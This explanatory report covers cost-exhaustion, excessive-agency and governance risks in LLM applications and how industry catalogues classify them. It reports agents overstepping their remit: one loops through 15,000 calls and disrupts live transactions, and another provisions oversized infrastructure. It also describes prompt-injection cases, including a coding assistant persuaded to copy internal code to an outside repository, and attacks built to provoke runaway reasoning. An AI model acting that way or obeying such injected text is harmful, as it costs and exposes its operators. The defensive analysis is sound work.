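# Security risks of unbounded consumption and weak governance in large language model applications

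## What are these risks, and why do language model applications have them?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Businesses use these models to build applications that answer customers' questions, search company documents or write code. Many of these businesses send text to a model run by a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, get text back, and pay for the computing.

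Three weaknesses can make a language model application costly or dangerous to the organisation that runs it. Unbounded consumption means that nothing effectively limits how much computing the application uses. Excessive agency means that the application can do more than its task requires, such as pay out money when its task is to answer questions. Weak governance means that nobody in the organisation has the duty, the information and the authority to notice trouble and step in.

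The first two terms come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. SC Media's summary of the project's 2026 list of ten risks names both, but weak governance has no entry of its own. According to OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the weakness exists where an application "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences". An inference is one run of a trained model to produce an output. Although that wording refers to users, some of the cases below show that an application can also run excessive inferences with no user present.

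### One request, from question to bill

A hypothetical online shop has a chat assistant to answer questions about deliveries. A customer types "Where is my order 4417?"

The message first reaches the host, the application code that calls the model. The host assembles the context, which is everything the model reads for one call: the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the new message, and a description of each tool. A tool is an external function that the application lets the model call. Here, one tool takes an order number and returns the parcel's status.

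The host sends all this to the provider along with a key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The provider's software splits the text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and runs the model on them. Some models generate reasoning tokens to work through the problem before they produce the final answer. The provider usually charges for every input and output token, including reasoning tokens.

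The model has no access to the order database. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The first call returns a structured request that names the order tool and gives 4417 as its argument. The host's code runs the query, then makes a second call containing the original messages, the model's tool request and the query result. This time the model writes that the parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday, and the host shows this reply to the customer.

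Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and question come to 1,000 tokens, the tool request to 50, the database result to 200 and the answer to 60. The first call uses 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, and the second uses 1,250 and 60. The shop pays for 2,360 tokens to answer a customer's five-word question, including the first 1,000 twice. Providers often discount repeated text, but they still charge for it.

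Anthropic describes the host's part as a loop in which the host runs the tool and calls the model again whenever the response is a tool request, and stops on any other response. The basic loop doesn't track the number of calls or the money spent, so a programmer has to add any limit, such as stopping the shop's assistant after ten calls. Anthropic caps the number of rounds for tools that run on its own servers, such as web search, but an application can send the paused conversation back to continue the work. A system in which the model chooses and carries out a series of actions this way is called an agent, and the shop's assistant is a simple one.

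### What sets these applications apart

A conventional order-tracking page runs the same query for every visitor, so the cost of a visit hardly varies. The cost of using a language model assistant for the same task depends on how much text the model generates and how many tools it calls, which aren't known when the question arrives. The assistant needs one lookup if a customer gives the order number, but may need a dozen if the customer asks about "the blue one I bought for my sister".

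The clearest evidence of how much consumption can vary comes from coding agents. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each. When the same model repeated the same problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The researchers also had models estimate their own consumption before starting. Every model's estimates were too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. Human ratings of difficulty were also a poor guide. Of the tasks that experts had rated at under fifteen minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A delivery assistant has far fewer opportunities to take unnecessary steps than an agent working in a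 code repository, so the factor of 30 should not be applied to it. The factor of two seems a safer expectation, though Bai and colleagues did not test customer service.

Even a correct token count is not enough to calculate the cost of a task, because the price per token depends on the model. According to *ACEM* (2026), a paper on estimating the cost of software agents, prices vary roughly a hundredfold across a single provider's models. Forecasts can improve once a task is under way. The method in *TokenCast* (2026) updates its estimate of the remaining consumption after each call, without any extra model calls, so a host can act on the estimate mid-task. Billing data is much less useful for acting mid-task. InfoQ (2026) reported that on Amazon's cloud, the activity log records a model call within minutes, but the cost appears in billing data a day later.

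The second difference is who can influence the program. In a conventional application, code written in advance determines what happens to the customer's text. A language model reads the shop's instructions and the customer's text as one sequence of tokens, and its next action depends on all of them. This makes possible prompt injection, in which text that the model reads as data steers it as an instruction would. The text can come from the customer, or from a product review, email or delivery note that the host fetches through a tool. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's incident-response business, warns that a single poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into a route for an intruder.

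Security researchers have shown this on widely sold products. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, describes how the firm Capsule Security found that attackers could use public forms to make agents built on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce leak company data. Microsoft and Salesforce both issued patches. A Mandiant test described in Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) appears to have needed no software flaw. The testers told a company's internal coding assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and gave it an access token for an outside repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal code there. The repository was on GitHub, which the company had approved as a destination, so the assistant only used permissions it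 already had.

Language model applications are also easy to deploy. A sample in Anthropic's documentation makes a complete model request, including a tool description, in 30 short lines, one of which contains the key. An employee with a payment card can open an account, obtain a key and put an assistant in front of customers without the purchasing or security department knowing. The sample limits the length of that one response, but it has no field for who is responsible for the application, what data it may access, or when someone should check whether it is still needed. An organisation has to decide these things itself, and the software works just as well without those decisions.

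### How the weaknesses combine

The shop's developer connected the assistant to the payment system through a ready-made package of functions that included refunds. Answering questions about deliveries does not require refunds, but nobody removed the refund function. The host repeats its loop for as long as the model keeps producing tool requests. The developer has since moved to another team, and the provider's invoices go to a mailbox that no one opens.

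A customer complains to a shop about a late parcel. The model responds with a refund request, which fails because the currency field in the order record is blank. It then sends another request with a different amount, and another with a different format. Each attempt resends the whole conversation plus the latest error message, which adds to the shop's bill. If one of these requests succeeds, the shop has also paid out a sum that no employee approved.

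Removing the refund function would have prevented the payout, though the model could still have looped on order lookups. A limit of ten calls would have kept the computing bill small, but a wrong refund can happen on the first call. An owner watching live activity could have stopped both problems, but only after noticing them, and an owner who waited for the invoice would have learned of them a day late. These fixes overlap, but none replaces the others, which is one reason to treat the three weaknesses together.

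*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a similar Mandiant case at a global financial-services provider. The company had set an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and given it read and write access to billing databases. When a formatting tool failed on a record with a corrupted empty value, the agent kept trying corrections in a loop. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. Churchill, who writes for an AI vendor, blames the lack of a limit that would halt the agent; a dashboard would only have reported on it afterwards. That explanation fits the facts given. It is harder to say whether the agent also had excessive agency, since reconciling a ledger may well require some write access.

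### Attack and accident

No attacker had any part in the ledger case. The same weaknesses serve attackers too, and on an invoice the two can look identical.

In a denial of wallet attack, someone floods an application with work to run up its operator's bill, which can happen even if the service stays up. A thief with a stolen key can skip the application and run models directly on the victim's account. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (Wiggers) describes a three-person agency that was billed $14,000 for one day after attackers extracted its access keys. It also describes an autonomous agent that provisioned $6,531 of oversized infrastructure in 24 hours with no thief involved. Mandiant and Google's threat analysts have warned of criminal cases above $100,000 in a single day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026).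 Smaller losses are probably more common than the press suggests, because few people publicise them. In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the software executive Branden Jenkins says that losing that amount in one weekend was "pretty annoying".

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did harm with no attacker present. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for controlling agents, and a collection of known cases cannot show how often agents fail. The cases do establish that accidents deserve attention.

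The difference between accident and attack matters when an organisation chooses controls. Protecting keys and filtering out hostile text would not have helped with the ledger agent, whereas a hard limit on calls or spending caps the loss whatever the cause. Intent matters more when an agent has tools, because an attacker can methodically exploit a refund function that would otherwise misfire only occasionally. CX Today's *When AI Agents Take Actions* calls an agent that can authorise refunds or reset credentials a high-value target.

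Some people misuse a company's chatbot to get free computing. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers found the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering assistant would also write computer code. One of them worked out how the chat window communicated with the company's servers, and another connected it to a programming tool so that anyone could get coding help at Chipotle's expense. They wanted free computing and a joke, and Chipotle soon fixed the flaw. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor whom Gizmodo consulted, thought the misuse did not meaningfully affect the company's costs.

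### Who bears the loss

Under pay-per-token pricing, the account holder, in this case the shop, pays for everything its assistant processes and generates, no matter who caused the usage, unless the provider agrees to waive the charge. Customers pay nothing to chat, so they have no financial reason to be brief.

With a flat subscription such as ChatGPT Plus, by contrast, the user pays a largely fixed fee, so the provider absorbs nearly all the cost of an unusually heavy request. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and cites a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users' politeness to ChatGPT was costing the company "tens of millions of dollars". A business that buys tokens by the unit and sells its own assistant for a flat fee has costs that rise with use but a fixed income per customer.

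An organisation that hosts a model on its own machines isn't billed per token, but excess consumption uses up capacity and makes other users wait longer. Liu and colleagues simulated a server on which a tenth of the requests were malicious prompts, written to provoke very long reasoning, with each response capped at about 32,000 tokens. Those requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput left for everyone else. If the organisation rents machines and automatically adds more as demand rises, excess consumption also increases its rental bill.

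The three pricing arrangements don't affect what an application's words and actions cost the business that deploys it. A shop pays for a mistaken refund under any of them, and the same is true of promises. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued before a tribunal that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's statements. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary that discusses the case, argues that the business should be responsible because it chooses to deploy the bot and can monitor it, while customers can't tell which promises are authorised.

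## How do industry risk catalogues classify them?

A risk catalogue gives each known weakness a name and a number, so that developers, auditors and suppliers can tell whether they are discussing the same problem. For large language model (LLM) applications, a common starting point is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. Other catalogues cover unbounded consumption, excessive agency and weak governance to varying degrees, mostly because their makers set out to record different things.

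### Three editions of one list

OWASP began in 2001 as a volunteer project on website security, and its Top 10 for web applications became a standard reference for programmers. Its GenAI Security Project publishes the list for language models, which hundreds of practitioners help write. Some of them have a commercial interest in security. OWASP (2026) names several security vendors among the project's sponsors, and Steve Wilson, who founded the list, is an executive at the security company Exabeam.

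The 2023 edition of the OWASP Top 10 ranked Model Denial of Service fourth and Model Theft tenth. Denial of service meant requests that use so much computing that a service slows down or becomes expensive to run. Model theft meant copying a company's proprietary model. The 2025 edition, released in November 2024, merged the two into Unbounded Consumption and ranked it last. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a vendor's guide to that edition, describes an attack that takes little skill, in which a user can run up a large bill just by asking for an answer of some minimum length.

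The current edition of OWASP's LLM Top 10 is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth to sixth, and Excessive Agency, which was eighth in 2023, rose from sixth to third. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells penetration tests, correctly calls Unbounded Consumption's four-place rise the biggest on the list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor blog post, mistakenly says the biggest was Excessive Agency's three-place rise.

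The reshuffle also changed what the entry numbers refer to. LLM06 was Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and is Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition, so a citation of "LLM06" without a year in an audit report could refer to either. Confusion was a risk in the first weeks because OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese site for programmers.

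### What counts as unbounded consumption

OWASP illustrates the 2025 entry with seven examples. Four of them concern the use of computing:

- Attackers flood a model with inputs of varying length.
- Someone keeps sending inputs that exceed the context window, the largest amount of text the model can read in one call.
- Someone submits queries that take unusually long to process.
- Attackers start a large volume of operations to run up the bill, which is denial of wallet.

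The remaining examples concern the model itself. An outsider can collect enough answers to rebuild part of it, use its answers to train an imitation, or exploit the way it filters inputs to work out protected details of its construction. Although these attacks differ from a runaway bill, OWASP groups them together because they depend on the same lack of limits. The online shop from the previous section rents its model, so the provider would bear most of the loss from copying, and only the four computing examples matter much to the shop.

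None of the seven describes an agent that loops on its own, as the ledger agent did when it made 15,000 calls over one corrupted value. The 2026 edition comes closer. OWASP rebuilt the entry around cost asymmetry, where an attacker can trigger very expensive computing at almost no cost. Even the harmless question about order 4417 was asymmetric, since the customer typed five words for free and the shop paid for 2,360 tokens. According to Citadelo, the new entry lists three things that increase the asymmetry: models that reason at length before answering, models that process images or sound as well as text, and agents that turn one request into many operations. Eric adds that OWASP names the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting applications to external tools, as a way for one request to set off a chain of further work.

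As a result, limiting the number of requests no longer caps the cost. Eilon Cohen of the security firm Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that one user request "can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes". A shop that allows each customer twenty messages an hour has therefore not usefully limited its bill. OWASP now recommends controls that track tokens and spending, along with circuit breakers, which stop further calls once a set limit is crossed.

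Cost asymmetry describes attacks better than accidents. The sentence Invicti quotes from the entry begins with "Attackers" and mentions crafted prompts, stolen credentials and manipulated workflows. When an organisation's own agent gets stuck, there is no attacker spending little to make the organisation spend a lot. The recommended circuit breakers would still stop that agent, so the entry's advice applies to more cases than its explanation does.

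Excessive Agency changed less. OWASP still traces it to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy, and Citadelo found the recommended remedies much the same as in 2025. The entry rose because more organisations now run agents. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges the ten risks in rings according to their part in an attack. The outer ring holds ways in, the middle ring holds conditions that increase the damage, and the centre holds the final harms. Excessive Agency is in the middle ring, and its dashed outline shows that it can also play another part. A hidden instruction in a delivery note might be the way into the shop's system, and the unneeded refund function would then let the model pay out money instead of only giving a strange reply. Eric reads the diagram as advice to plan from the centre outward, so a shop should first decide which harm would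 be worst for it.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Earlier editions rested entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to sort the records into categories. There was enough detail to sort 6,639 of them, or 86%. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the records for one quarter. OWASP kept the records' share low so that one year of noisy data could not override the vote.

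The practitioners' vote and the incident record agreed on Excessive Agency. Michael Bargury of the agent-security company Zenity, whom OWASP quotes in its announcement, says they agree most clearly on this risk. Invicti and Citadelo report an equally close match for Sensitive Information Disclosure, which ranks second. The evidence is thinner for Unbounded Consumption. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another vendor's commentary, attributes its four-place rise to the practitioners' vote, at a time when runaway costs had become visible on invoices. Its sixth place therefore mainly reflects professional concern and does not show that such incidents have become more frequent.

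The voters' ranking and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which in this list means false or unsupported output that a person or program relies on. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record. It ended up seventh, two places higher than in 2025. OWASP attributes this to wrong answers now often leading to wrong actions, because models call tools and write code. The false answer from Air Canada's chatbot would count as misinformation. Mend.io concludes more broadly that practitioners think mostly about attackers, although many failures don't involve one.

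The choice of databases may account for part of misinformation's high position, and OWASP's figures cannot rule this out. A database of AI harms draws on cases that someone noticed and thought worth submitting, and a lawyer who cites an invented judgment in court is much easier to notice than an oversized cloud bill.

Prompt injection showed the opposite pattern. Voters ranked it first, but by incidents alone it would not have made the top ten at all. It kept first place, and a simple weighted average of ranks would not have produced that result. Suppose prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh in the record. Its average would be

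0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive Information Disclosure apparently came second in both rankings, which would give it an average rank of 2 and put it ahead of prompt injection. OWASP must have combined something other than the ranks alone, perhaps the underlying scores, or made an allowance for prompt injection.

### Do good defences explain the missing incidents?

OWASP justifies this allowance by arguing that security teams fight prompt injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database, which it calls a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's conclusion that "the public count understates the risk" that mature teams spend money to hold off.

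The reasoning is sound in principle, since good defences can keep the count of successful attacks low even when the underlying risk is high. But the count would also be low if few people attacked, if victims failed to notice, or if the attacks were recorded under another heading. To distinguish these explanations, OWASP would need to know how many attacks were attempted as well as how many succeeded, or to compare well-defended organisations with badly defended ones. Vulnerability databases do not provide the data for either approach.

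Some evidence weighs against OWASP's explanation. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told the same outlet that existing defences reduce the chance of a successful injection but none eliminates it. If attackers are gaining, better detection is unlikely to explain the low count, and containment is a more plausible cause. For example, a shop's AI assistant that can't issue refunds may follow a hidden instruction without paying out any money, and an attack that does no harm goes unreported.

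Labelling could matter just as much. When an instruction hidden in a delivery note makes an assistant reveal a customer's address, the cause is prompt injection and the result is disclosure of sensitive information. A classifier that sorts by result would count the case under Sensitive Information Disclosure rather than prompt injection. Part of the gap might therefore come from labelling rather than from defences that worked.

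The defence effect also makes the ranking impossible to disprove with incident counts. Many incidents would have been taken as evidence that prompt injection is dangerous, while a low count is taken as evidence that people are working hard to stop it. Prompt injection may well deserve first place, given how many applications read untrusted text, but the ranking is based on the experts' judgement and is not supported by the incident record.

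### What public records miss

A vulnerability database warns users of a product about its flaws, and its entries normally name the product, describe the flaw and point to a fix. The shop's missing limit on calls is in its own code, so no other customer needs a warning and no vendor will issue a patch. The ledger case became public because Mandiant, an incident-response firm, chose to describe it without naming the client.

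Victims may also discover the costs late. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that many providers set no limit on an account's tokens and add up the usage for the next bill. The owner of a stolen key may therefore learn of the theft only after heavy use. An owner who notices an unusual invoice may attribute it to a busy month, pay it, or quietly negotiate a refund. Data breach laws often require a company to report leaked personal data, but a large computing bill alone seldom triggers a duty to report.

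Researchers at MIT use a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, by cause and severity. They warn that the sample is biased, because the reports are submitted voluntarily and vary in quality, and that the model can misclassify them. OWASP's use of classifiers on a similar source calls for the same caution.

The word "incident" is also used broadly. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an open dataset, includes real breaches, published software flaws, attacks that researchers demonstrated, and one entry for each type of attack that certain testing tools can simulate. Its release notice gives a total of 7,725 records, close to OWASP's 7,714, but that does not show that the two collections are the same. In such a total, a published flaw that nobody exploited can count the same as a theft that cost a company $100,000. These counts can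 show which problems researchers have documented, but not how likely a particular application is to run up a ruinous bill or how large the bill would be.

### The same assistant in other catalogues

OWASP now keeps a second list for cases in which the model is more than a component. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, covers models that choose actions, call tools and carry memory from one session to the next. The entries run from ASI01 to ASI10:

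- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack
- ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation
- ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse
- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities
- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution
- ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning
- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication
- ASI08, Cascading Failures
- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation
- ASI10, Rogue Agents

No entry deals only with consumption. OWASP's examples of tool misuse (ASI02) include a tool with more power than the task requires and a loop of costly calls, so the shop's refund function and its runaway requests both fall under that entry. Mend.io suggests choosing between the two OWASP lists by asking whether a system can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can change. The shop's assistant calls tools and can move money, so its developer needs both lists, even though most people would call it a chatbot.

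MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps two catalogues that differ in a more basic way. ATLAS records the techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. The 2025 OWASP entry refers to several of them, including two that concern the use of computing. These are Denial of ML Service (since renamed Denial of AI Service) and Cost Harvesting, in which an adversary drives up the victim's running costs. Both require an adversary. A customer who floods the shop's assistant to run up the shop's bill is therefore engaged in Cost Harvesting, but ATLAS has no category for an assistant that runs up the same bill by looping because a currency field is blank.

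MITRE's other catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists flaws in all kinds of software. OWASP links Unbounded Consumption to CWE-400, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption. The missing call limit is a weakness in this sense whether an attacker, an ordinary customer or a faulty record sets off the loop. Because CWE-400 is so broad, it contains nothing specific to language models and applies equally to a program that fills a disk with log files.

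OWASP's list of risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another, shows that pay-per-use losses are older than language model applications. The 2023 edition has an entry called Unrestricted Resource Consumption. In one of that entry's scenarios, an attacker's script keeps requesting password resets, and the company pays a telephone supplier for every text message. The shop's assistant has the same weakness, and the price of each request is also unknown in advance.

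NIST AI 600-1 (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2024) covers the risks of generative AI to society as well as to its operator. Its twelve categories include harmful bias, false output and help with building weapons. An attack that takes an LLM application offline falls under information security, which includes keeping systems available. No category specifically covers an application that stays online but costs too much to run.

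| Catalogue | The assistant makes runaway calls | It has a refund function it does not need | Nobody is responsible for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | LLM03 Excessive Agency | No entry |
| OWASP agentic list, 2025 | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | ASI02, and ASI03 if its access rights are too broad | No entry |
| MITRE ATLAS | Cost Harvesting or Denial of AI Service, if an adversary causes it | Only an adversary's use of the function | No entry |
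| CWE | CWE-400 Uncontrolled Resource Consumption | CWE-250 Execution with Unnecessary Privileges | No entry |
| OWASP API list, 2023 | API4 Unrestricted Resource Consumption | API5 Broken Function Level Authorization, if customers can reach staff functions | API9 Improper Inventory Management, in part |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Information security, if the service fails | No close match | Recommended management actions |

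These placements are matters of judgement, and careful analysts could disagree on some of them. In a paper for the 2026 Americas Conference on Information Systems, Ogbanufe and Agrawal compared 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's list and found substantial but uneven agreement. ATLAS had few cases for some OWASP categories, and OWASP's categories did not capture the preparations adversaries make before an attack. An organisation that adopts only one catalogue will therefore inherit its gaps. The paper also found that some weaknesses depended on whether a system handled text, images or another kind of input.

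### Where weak governance appears

Four of the six catalogues in the table have no entry for an application that nobody is responsible for, because they describe problems in the software itself. If two shops ran identical code but only one had an owner who read the alerts, a tester who examined only the code would find no difference between them.

OWASP includes governance among its remedies for unbounded consumption. The last two of the fifteen measures in its 2025 entry on the risk are a central inventory of the models in use and a deployment process with tracking and approval. The measure just before them concerns access to model repositories and training environments, so all three were probably written to address model theft. That would explain why the entry, which is largely about computing costs, recommends an inventory but does not specify who should review the bills.

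The Improper Inventory Management entry in OWASP's API list comes closest to an exception. It treats not knowing which interfaces are running, or in which versions, as a weakness in its own right. Forgotten interfaces stay open after people stop maintaining them. The same could happen to the shop's assistant now that its developer has moved to another team, but neither of OWASP's AI lists has an equivalent entry.

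Management frameworks deal with how an organisation handles AI risk. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which AI 600-1 adapts to generative AI, has four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and outside auditors can certify that an organisation complies with it. The guide *NIST AI RMF and ISO 42001 vs the OWASP LLM Top 10* says, "Frameworks govern process; OWASP names specific threats". Under either framework, the shop would have to make someone accountable for the assistant, but that person would not learn from either one that a ready-made payment package had included a refund function.

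Infosecurity Magazine reports that in June 2026 OWASP released a maturity framework for judging how far an organisation's governance has kept pace with the agents it deploys. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) followed in September and links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. A security team can use it to find which control addresses a given risk, but not to check whether anyone has put that control into practice.

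### Can anyone test against such a list?

Critics say that a top ten list makes people aware of risks without explaining how to test for them. The anonymous reference page *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes the list as "risk descriptions, not control baselines", so an organisation cannot derive a test plan from it directly. OWASP similarly described the 2021 edition of its older web Top 10 as primarily an awareness document and directed readers who wanted verifiable requirements to a separate standard.

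The wording of the 2025 entry supports the critics. OWASP advises developers to reject inputs that exceed "reasonable size limits" and to prevent "excessive" use of resources, but gives no figures. Two testers with different ideas of what is reasonable could reach opposite verdicts on the shop's assistant. Customers therefore learn very little from a company's claim to "comply with the OWASP Top 10".

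OWASP probably could not supply the figures, though, because the right limit depends on the task. Ten calls are plenty for a question about a parcel but far too few for an agent repairing a large program. Once the shop has set its limit at ten, a tester can give the assistant a task that needs eleven calls and check that the host refuses the last one. The same applies to Excessive Agency. A tester can list the assistant's functions in minutes, but can call the refund function excessive only if someone has written down what the assistant is for. The lists become testable once an organisation makes these decisions, which requires someone to own the application.

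Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, raised a more fundamental doubt when he spoke to ReversingLabs. He argues that an agent generates its behaviour anew on each run, so nobody can inspect and approve it beforehand as they would a conventional program. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system correct itself, and he thinks that restricting agents too tightly would stop them from repairing their own faults. His point about inspection is a good one when applied to the model's choices. Bai and colleagues found variation between repeated runs, so an assistant that behaves well in one test may not do so in another.

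The objection applies less to limits enforced outside the model. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login and access software, told the same outlet that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. The host's code can refuse every call over a set limit, whatever the model writes, and an assistant whose credentials do not cover refunds cannot issue one. A tester can check both without predicting the model's behaviour.

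## How can one short request consume so much computing?

A twenty-word request from a customer can cause a model to generate tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Attackers write such requests on purpose, but many legitimate questions have the same effect.

### Reading takes one pass, writing takes thousands

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the entire context in a single pass through its network. In decode, it writes the response one token at a time, with another pass for each token. In the shop assistant's second call about order 4417, the model read 1,250 input tokens in one pass, then needed about 60 more passes to write a one-sentence reply about a parcel. A response of 32,000 tokens needs about 32,000 passes.

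Decode also ties up memory. To avoid processing the whole context again for every new token, the serving software keeps intermediate results for all the tokens so far in a key-value cache. The cache takes up memory on the processors that run the model, grows with every token, and stays there until the response ends. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on a server with four old consumer graphics cards and a small open model. The server received ten hostile prompts a minute, and each response could run to 32,768 tokens. At first no card used more than 4 GB of memory. After 80 prompts the busiest card was using 8 GB, close to its limit, and many requests failed or timed out. A commercial service has far more memory and would take longer to fill, but its users also share processors, so one customer's long response can slow down everyone else's.

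A response normally ends when the model generates a special end token. Liu and colleagues give the length of a response as the smallest of three numbers:

tokens generated = min(L_stop, L_cap, K − L_in)

L_stop is the length at which the model would stop on its own. L_cap is any maximum the provider or application has set, and K − L_in is the room left in the context window after the input. Attackers try to raise L_stop. Defenders have little direct control over it, but they can set L_cap.

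### The cost of one request

Liu and colleagues approximate the cost of a request as

cost ≈ κ(input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ (kappa) is the cost of processing one token, including computation, memory and energy. The shop's second call cost about 1,310κ. If the model had also generated 7,000 reasoning tokens, the call would have cost 8,310κ, more than six times as much, and the customer would have seen the same sentence about the parcel.

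The formula counts every token alike, so it understates the cost of long responses, because providers generally charge more for output than for input. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives prices for GPT-5.5 Pro of $60 per million input tokens and $270 per million output tokens. At those prices, the shop's second call would cost about 9 cents, and the 7,000 reasoning tokens would add $1.89. The token count would rise sixfold and the bill nearly 22-fold. A shop would have no good reason to use such an expensive model to track parcels, but wherever output costs more than input, added reasoning tokens raise the bill faster than the token count.

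Each new token also takes more computing as a response grows, because it draws on all the tokens before it. The last thousand tokens of a long response therefore take more work than the first thousand. Liu and colleagues account for this with a term that grows with the square of the number of generated tokens, though it makes little difference for a 60-token reply.

### From sponge examples to reasoning models

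*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a single well-formed request of normal size causes far more work than it should. An ordinary denial-of-service attack, by contrast, floods a server with requests. The paper compares these single-request attacks to older ones on conventional software, where one input forces a program down its slowest path. Limits on the number or size of requests often let such an input through.

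Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2020 that neural networks have this weakness. They called their inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarised the work and stressed that inputs of the same size could need very different amounts of time and energy. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge examples raised energy use and delay roughly 30-fold on language models whose internals the researchers could inspect. One input also increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, put the increase for translation at up to 6,000-fold.

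Some early attacks made each step of the computation use more resources, for instance by defeating hardware that saves energy by skipping zeros. Later attacks made translation systems take more steps, using tiny changes to a sentence that could delay the end token until the output reached its maximum length. Researchers then applied this idea to large language models by searching for strings that suppress the end token. The best-known method, Engorgio, needs access to the model's internals and produces gibberish prompts. When Liu and colleagues tried these prompts on ten models that the method had not been tuned to, the average response never exceeded 731 tokens.

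Reasoning models are easier to exploit because attackers don't need to suppress the end token if the model will work on a problem for 20,000 tokens before producing it. Even without an attacker, these models sometimes reason at great length over sums as simple as 2 + 3. Wang and colleagues exploited this tendency by automatically mixing the premises and questions of different maths problems until the results were no longer logically coherent. On one set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's longest response rose from 467 tokens to 12,206.

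### Overthinking and unbounded drift

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of excessively long response by whether the extra text still serves the task and whether the model is still on course to stop. In overthinking, both conditions hold. The model rechecks its work, tries another approach or explains too much, but eventually finishes. In unbounded drift, at least one condition fails, and the model may repeat itself or keep extending its own text. Overthinking only raises L_stop, but drift in effect removes it, so the response ends only when it reaches the cap or fills the context window.

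A response of 20,000 tokens might be a repetitive loop or a long, varied and pointless argument, so length alone cannot distinguish them. The difference matters when choosing a defence, because software that looks for repetition can halt the loop but will miss the argument. Li and colleagues tested a detector that ended responses in which the same four-token sequences kept recurring. The responses kept returning to the same points in different words, and the server still collapsed after a few dozen hostile prompts.

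That result also shows that the boundary between overthinking and drift is blurred. Li and colleagues describe their attack as causing infinite thinking and non-terminating loops, yet Zhang and colleagues list it under overthinking. Zhang's group accepts that one response can begin as overthinking and turn into drift, and classifies such cases by whatever mainly keeps the response going.

### ReasoningBomb

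Liu and colleagues developed ReasoningBomb, an attack that makes models overthink. They trained one reasoning model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that make other models reason for as long as possible. This training requires a score for each attempt, and the obvious score is the length of the victim model's response. But as the attack improves, each score takes longer to measure. In a test with seven increasingly strong prompts, the time per response rose from 23 to 191 seconds.

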